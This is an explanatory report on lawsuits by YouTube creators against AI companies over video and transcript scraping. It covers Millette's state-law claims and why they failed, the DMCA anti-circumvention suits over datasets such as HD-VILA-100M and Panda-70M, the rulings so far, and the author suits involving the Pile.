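Later references to the report have mostly been in journalism. In October 2024, Tubefilter (2024) still cited the Pile as a reason creators needed more control, in an article about Calliope Networks, a startup that planned to license their videos for training. There is less sign of the report in research. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), a study of where AI training data comes from, cites a different outlet, 404 Media, for a lawsuit over Nvidia's scraping of YouTube. Neither the OECD's summary of the Apple suit nor its second entry on the same case, *Apple Sued for Using YouTube Videos to Train AI Models Without Permission* (2026), mentions Proof News, but there was no particular reason to, since the suit concerns other data.

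In September 2025, Reisner published "AI Is Coming for YouTube Creators" in The Atlantic, about datasets that companies had used to develop video generators. Judging by Tubefilter's *AI is trained on YouTube videos* (2025), he used much the same method as in 2024. He found over 15.8 million videos from more than 2 million channels, according to No Film School's *Big Tech Scraped Nearly 16 Million YouTube Videos to Train AI*. That is about 90 times as many videos as YouTube Subtitles covered, and these datasets contained the videos themselves rather than just transcripts.

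The distinction between collecting data and using it was also less clear. Nieman Lab (2025) reported that Microsoft's researchers had collected one of the datasets, HD-VILA-100M, which Meta, Snap, Tencent and ByteDance then used. Runway, which sells a video generator, had compiled its own. Tubefilter nevertheless said that companies like Nvidia and Meta don't take the videos from YouTube themselves, but Reisner lists both on his website among the companies that "have downloaded millions of videos".

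In an editor's note about its search tool, The Atlantic warned that a company may have left out some of the videos in a dataset when it trained a model. beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025) reproduces the note. The same caution applies to the 2024 search tool that Proof News titled "Search the YouTube Videos Secretly Powering Generative AI".

Pakman's videos appeared in the datasets again, this time more than 15,000 of them. He told Nieman Lab he understood that AI training often involves scraping public data, but that taking so much from one creator felt like "large-scale extraction of intellectual property without consent". In 2024 he had mainly talked about payment. Sam Seder, whose politics show The Majority Report had over 11,000 videos in the datasets, didn't much mind other YouTubers reusing his clips, because they add commentary and he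 gets something back. He saw no such exchange with AI companies. Seder has not registered his videos with the US Copyright Office, which creators generally must do before they can sue for infringement, and he said he couldn't afford the filing fees and lawyers.

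## What the YouTubers' lawsuits alleged and which reporting they cited

David Millette, a YouTube user from Massachusetts, sued OpenAI and Google on 2 August 2024, two and a half weeks after Proof News published its findings, and sued Nvidia on 14 August. All three suits were proposed class actions, meaning that a court had not yet decided whether Millette could sue on behalf of a whole group. His complaints against OpenAI and Nvidia relied on reporting by The New York Times and, indirectly, by the technology news site 404 Media. Neither complaint mentions the Proof News investigation, though the timing suggests a link.

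### Millette's evidence

Millette's *Class Action Complaint* (2024) against OpenAI is about transcripts, the same kind of material as YouTube Subtitles. It cites the New York Times rather than Proof News. The Times had reported in April that an OpenAI team, including the company's president, Greg Brockman, had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube video. The Proof News article came out three months later and did not name OpenAI, so its findings would have been little use as evidence.

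Millette also pointed out that OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio, while two of the largest public speech collections together contain about 450,000 hours. This suggests that OpenAI got a lot of audio elsewhere, but not that it came from YouTube. The argument also concerns Whisper's training data, while Millette was suing over the language models behind ChatGPT.

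The Times report is better evidence, but it doesn't connect OpenAI to Millette's videos. He alleged that OpenAI had transcribed his videos, but he didn't name any of them or explain how he knew. Creators could check whether their videos were in the YouTube Subtitles dataset, but Millette had no similar way to check OpenAI's data.

Millette's *Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleged that Nvidia had used footage to develop a video model called Cosmos. His evidence came from articles in Firstpost, Computerworld, Engadget and Tom's Hardware, all covering a 404 Media investigation of 5 August that was based on leaked Nvidia documents. Legal Dive incorrectly reported that the suit cited 404 Media itself. 404 Media also misreported the suit, saying that Millette had accused Nvidia of breaking "federal labor laws".

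According to the articles Millette cited, Nvidia employees ran a free video downloader on virtual machines (simulated computers that a company can rent in large numbers), which kept changing their internet addresses so that YouTube would not block them. The machines could reportedly download about 80 years of video a day, or roughly 700,000 hours. At that rate, Nvidia would have needed less than two days to match the million hours in the Times report. Millette also quoted an estimate that Nvidia had downloaded 100,000 videos and listed 38.5 million video URLs.

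Nvidia had declined to comment to Proof News, but it responded to this suit. It told Legal Dive that it was complying with "the letter and spirit of the law", that anyone may learn facts and ideas from public sources, and that the legal system encourages new and transformative works. Nvidia didn't say in the statement whether it had downloaded the videos, and its arguments were mostly about copyright, which Millette had not yet raised.

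Millette's complaints mention $5 million because federal courts can generally hear a large class action under state law only if more than that amount is at stake. He did not ask for $5 million, although the suits are commonly described that way. In the OpenAI suit, he left the amount of damages to the court or jury.

### Why the state-law claims failed

Millette originally made two claims against each company. The first was unjust enrichment, a state-law claim that a defendant unfairly kept a benefit without paying for it. The second was that using the videos without permission was an unfair business practice under California law.

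The complaints do not explain why Millette left out copyright, but registration is the likely reason. Few YouTubers register their videos, so few could sue for infringement. Millette wanted to represent hundreds of thousands of creators, by his estimate, and a copyright claim would have excluded most of them. His state-law claims required no registration.

The disadvantage was preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. OpenAI asked the court in December 2024 to dismiss the state-law claims as "squarely preempted by the Copyright Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gets State Claims Cut From YouTubers' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). The argument goes roughly like this:

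1. Federal law displaces a state-law claim if it concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one that copyright already provides, such as the right to control copying.
2. Copyright covers videos, whether or not their owners have registered them.
3. Millette's grievance was that OpenAI had copied videos without permission and profited from them, which is what a copyright owner would complain about.
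4. His state-law claims could therefore survive only if they contained something substantially different, such as a broken promise.

Millette did allege that OpenAI was likely to deceive consumers. But the supposed deception was that OpenAI hadn't credited the videos, and I doubt a court would have found this different enough.

Creators with unregistered videos can't sue for infringement until they register them, and preemption bars them from making the same complaint under state law instead.

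By the time OpenAI filed its motion, a second creator, Ruslana Petryazhna, had joined Millette as a plaintiff, and they had added a copyright claim and a claim under Massachusetts law. They then chose not to defend the state-law claims. On 24 March 2025, Judge Edward Davila dismissed those claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring them again, and let the copyright claim proceed (Davila, 2025, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*). He didn't rule on the preemption argument because nobody had opposed it.

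Judge Davila also dismissed the state law claims in the Google suit, and Millette withdrew the Nvidia suit while keeping the right to sue again, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Davila dismisses, without opposition, Millette's state law claims v. OpenAI, Google*. The blog, which tracks copyright suits against AI companies, called the three cases one of the "stranger" sets in the field. Petryazhna later dropped the Google suit. That left only the OpenAI suit, which had moved to New York, where Judge Sidney Stein was handling a group of copyright cases against the company (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *YouTube creator Petryazhna (of Millette suit) voluntarily dismisses suit v. Google*).

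The plaintiffs probably lost little by conceding the state-law claims. In his *Opinion and Order* of December 2025, Stein dismissed an unjust enrichment claim that the publisher Ziff Davis had brought against OpenAI in the same proceedings.

### Ted Entertainment's suits over copied video

In November 2025 three other YouTube businesses sued Nvidia using a different approach. They were Ted Entertainment, Ethan and Hila Klein's company, which runs h3h3Productions and has more than 2.6 million subscribers; Matt Fisher, who makes golf videos as MrShortGame Golf; and Golfholics, another golf channel. They had also sued ByteDance and Meta by the time they sued Snap in January 2026. The Snap case was the 75th US copyright suit against an AI company, by the count in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Ted Entertainment sues Snap for DMCA anti-circumvention violation for YouTube videos* (2026). Suits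 against Apple, Amazon and OpenAI followed.

These suits use an anti-circumvention claim, which requires the plaintiffs to show that a company bypassed a technical lock on copyrighted work. The claim comes from the federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), so federal copyright law doesn't preempt it. Another reason for choosing it, according to Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) against Nvidia, is that most YouTube videos aren't registered with the Copyright Office and the claim doesn't require registration.

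The suits depend on how AI developers get their video data. The video datasets in these suits contain only YouTube addresses and timestamps, so a company that wants the footage has to get it somewhere else, and the plaintiffs allege that it came directly from YouTube. The Pile contains the subtitles themselves, so a company that downloaded it did not have to bypass any technical protections on YouTube to get them. The same legal approach therefore wouldn't help most creators in the Proof News dataset.

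The complaints against Nvidia and Apple describe four of these datasets:

| Dataset | YouTube videos | Clips | Suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD-VILA-100M | 3,098,462 | about 100 million | Nvidia |
| HD-VG-130M | 1,549,408 | about 130 million | Nvidia |
| HowTo100M | 1,238,911 | over 100 million | Nvidia |
| Panda-70M | 3,098,462 | 70.8 million | Apple |

Snap made Panda-70M from HD-VILA-100M and released it in 2024 for non-commercial research. The complaints list the same number of videos for both datasets, so the figure for Panda-70M may actually be the count for the larger HD-VILA-100M.

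The plaintiffs count every clip as a separate violation, on the theory that Nvidia had to retrieve the source video again for each one. That theory seems doubtful, since a developer can download a video once and then cut it up. The DMCA provides for damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. At the minimum rate, damages for HD-VG-130M alone would be about $26 billion if the court counted clips and about $310 million if it counted videos. Both figures are too high for this class, which includes only creators in the United States.

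The evidence against Nvidia is unusually direct and comes largely from the 404 Media investigation. This time the plaintiffs cite Samantha Cole's article itself and reproduce its screenshots of internal messages. In one exchange, an employee who worried about the legality of downloading YouTube videos was told that it was an "executive decision" with "umbrella approval". This suggests that managers knew about the downloading, though it doesn't prove that it was illegal. The plaintiffs overstate one detail when they write that Nvidia had "downloaded" 38.5 million video URLs. According to the coverage Millette quoted, Nvidia had only compiled them.

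Ted Entertainment's *Consolidated Class Action Complaint*, filed on 3 April 2026, relies on a research paper about the video generator STIV for its claims against Apple. The paper's 14 Apple authors wrote that "our data sources include Panda-70M". The same kind of evidence connected Apple's OpenELM to the Pile. The plaintiffs had no leaked messages to cite against Apple, and they do not mention Proof News, which Gadget Review credited in its article about the suit.

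The STIV paper is good evidence that Apple trained on clips from Panda-70M. The plaintiffs found 508 of their videos in the dataset, most from the two h3h3 channels. The paper is much weaker evidence of how Apple got the footage. The plaintiffs allege that Apple used the free download program yt-dlp, or a similar tool, and rotated internet addresses to avoid being blocked. They infer this from the number of videos involved, which is reasonable, but they would still need Apple's internal records to confirm it.

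Amazon told a Seattle court that the plaintiffs had failed to connect the company to particular datasets and that their claims about its video model, Nova Reel, were "entirely speculative", as Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reported.

### Whether YouTube's locks control access

The main legal dispute is whether YouTube's locks control access to videos or only prevent copying. The DMCA forbids people from bypassing a lock that controls access to a work. If a lock only prevents copying, the law forbids selling tools that defeat it, but not defeating it. A library that keeps a manuscript in a locked cabinet is controlling access. If it lets anyone read the manuscript but disables the photocopier, it is controlling only copying.

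Nvidia argues that YouTube, like the second library, has only copying controls. It said that Congress left people free to get around such controls to make fair use of works (Law360's *Ted Entertainment, Inc. et al v. Nvidia Corporation*). In May 2026 it added that the creators had made their videos freely available to anyone with an internet connection (MLex's *Nvidia pushes to dismiss amended US DMCA claims over YouTube scraping* (2026)). In its motion to dismiss, Meta also argued that YouTube has only copying controls, and that the creators had no standing to sue (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta seeks dismissal of Ted Entertainment's DMCA case based on YouTube videos* (2026)). Apple argued that the creators were suing under the wrong part of the law (Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*).

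The creators reply that watching a video is not the same as having access to it. YouTube sends a video in short pieces for its own player to assemble, and viewers never receive the whole file. In the Apple suit they list five locks:

- A "rolling cipher" scrambles part of the file's address. YouTube's player runs code to unscramble it, and yt-dlp imitates that code.
- YouTube slows down or blocks internet addresses that make too many requests.
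- The links to a video's pieces expire quickly and work only for one viewing session.
- CAPTCHA tests ask suspicious visitors to prove that they are human.
- Digital tokens check that a request comes from an approved player.

This account is much better than the one in the original Nvidia complaint, which treated YouTube's terms of service as though they contained technical protections, even though a contract can only forbid downloading, not block it.

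The companies have a decent argument that the rolling cipher doesn't control access, because anyone can see and hear the whole video without defeating it. Their argument seems weaker for blocked addresses and CAPTCHA tests. If YouTube refuses to serve a machine at all, that machine can't play the video either, which looks more like controlling access.

### The rulings so far

Most of the judges known to have ruled on these claims have let them go forward. In one case, record companies accused Udio, which makes an AI music generator, of ripping songs from YouTube. Udio argued that YouTube's rolling cipher only controlled copying, but Judge Alvin Hellerstein found it plausible that the cipher controlled access. He noted that the federal appeals court for New York was due to decide the same issue in another case, Yout, and invited the parties to alert him when it did, according to Chat GPT Is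 Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein denies Udio's motion to dismiss DMCA anti-circumvention claim* (2026).

In June 2026, the creators suing Snap told the court that every district court to consider the issue had refused to find that YouTube's measures fall outside the DMCA's access rule (MLex's *YouTube creators oppose Snap motion to dismiss US copyright claims* (2026)). Judge André Birotte Jr. let their suit proceed on 19 August, as MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reported.

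ByteDance lost its motion on 2 October. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that the creators had plausibly alleged both that they were harmed and that ByteDance had circumvented "at least some" of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. The limit to "at least some" may not matter much, because the creators argue that bypassing any one access control breaks the law. The finding on harm weakens Meta's argument about standing, though it doesn't bind the judge in Meta's case.

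A week later, Judge Richard Seeborg let the suit against Apple go forward, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). In November, a New York judge let a separate proposed class action by YouTube users against Runway proceed, finding the allegations sufficient at that stage, Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reported. The Yout appeal could matter more for Runway than for Apple, Snap or ByteDance, because decisions of New York's appeals court do not bind judges in California.

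In the December 2025 ruling, Stein also dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented the publisher's robots.txt files. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes this as the first such decision in an AI copyright case. The outcome differs from the YouTube rulings but doesn't really conflict with them, because a scraper can ignore robots.txt without defeating anything, while it has to imitate YouTube's player to get past the rolling cipher.

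All of these rulings came on motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim, as Hellerstein (2026) explained in the Udio case. So no judge has found that Apple, Snap, ByteDance or Runway bypassed YouTube's locks. The plaintiffs still have to prove that, and a court has to decide whether they can represent other creators. OpenAI's motion was still in dispute on 24 August, the date of Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

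### Lawsuits over the Pile

The Proof News findings were more relevant to suits about the Pile, and authors brought the main ones. The first came before the investigation, in March 2024, when a group of authors sued Nvidia, alleging that it had trained language models on unlawful copies of their books in the Pile. A judge later let at least part of the case proceed, according to Susman Godfrey, a law firm that represents the plaintiffs.

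The three authors who sued Anthropic in August 2024 made a similar allegation about Claude. A month earlier, Anthropic had confirmed to Proof News that it had used the Pile in Claude. Such confirmation helps authors, who usually can't inspect a company's training data before they sue. It supports the claim that Claude was trained on Books3, the part of the Pile that contained pirated books, unless Anthropic had removed Books3 first, but it doesn't show whether the copying was lawful. The $1.5 billion settlement that followed covered only books.
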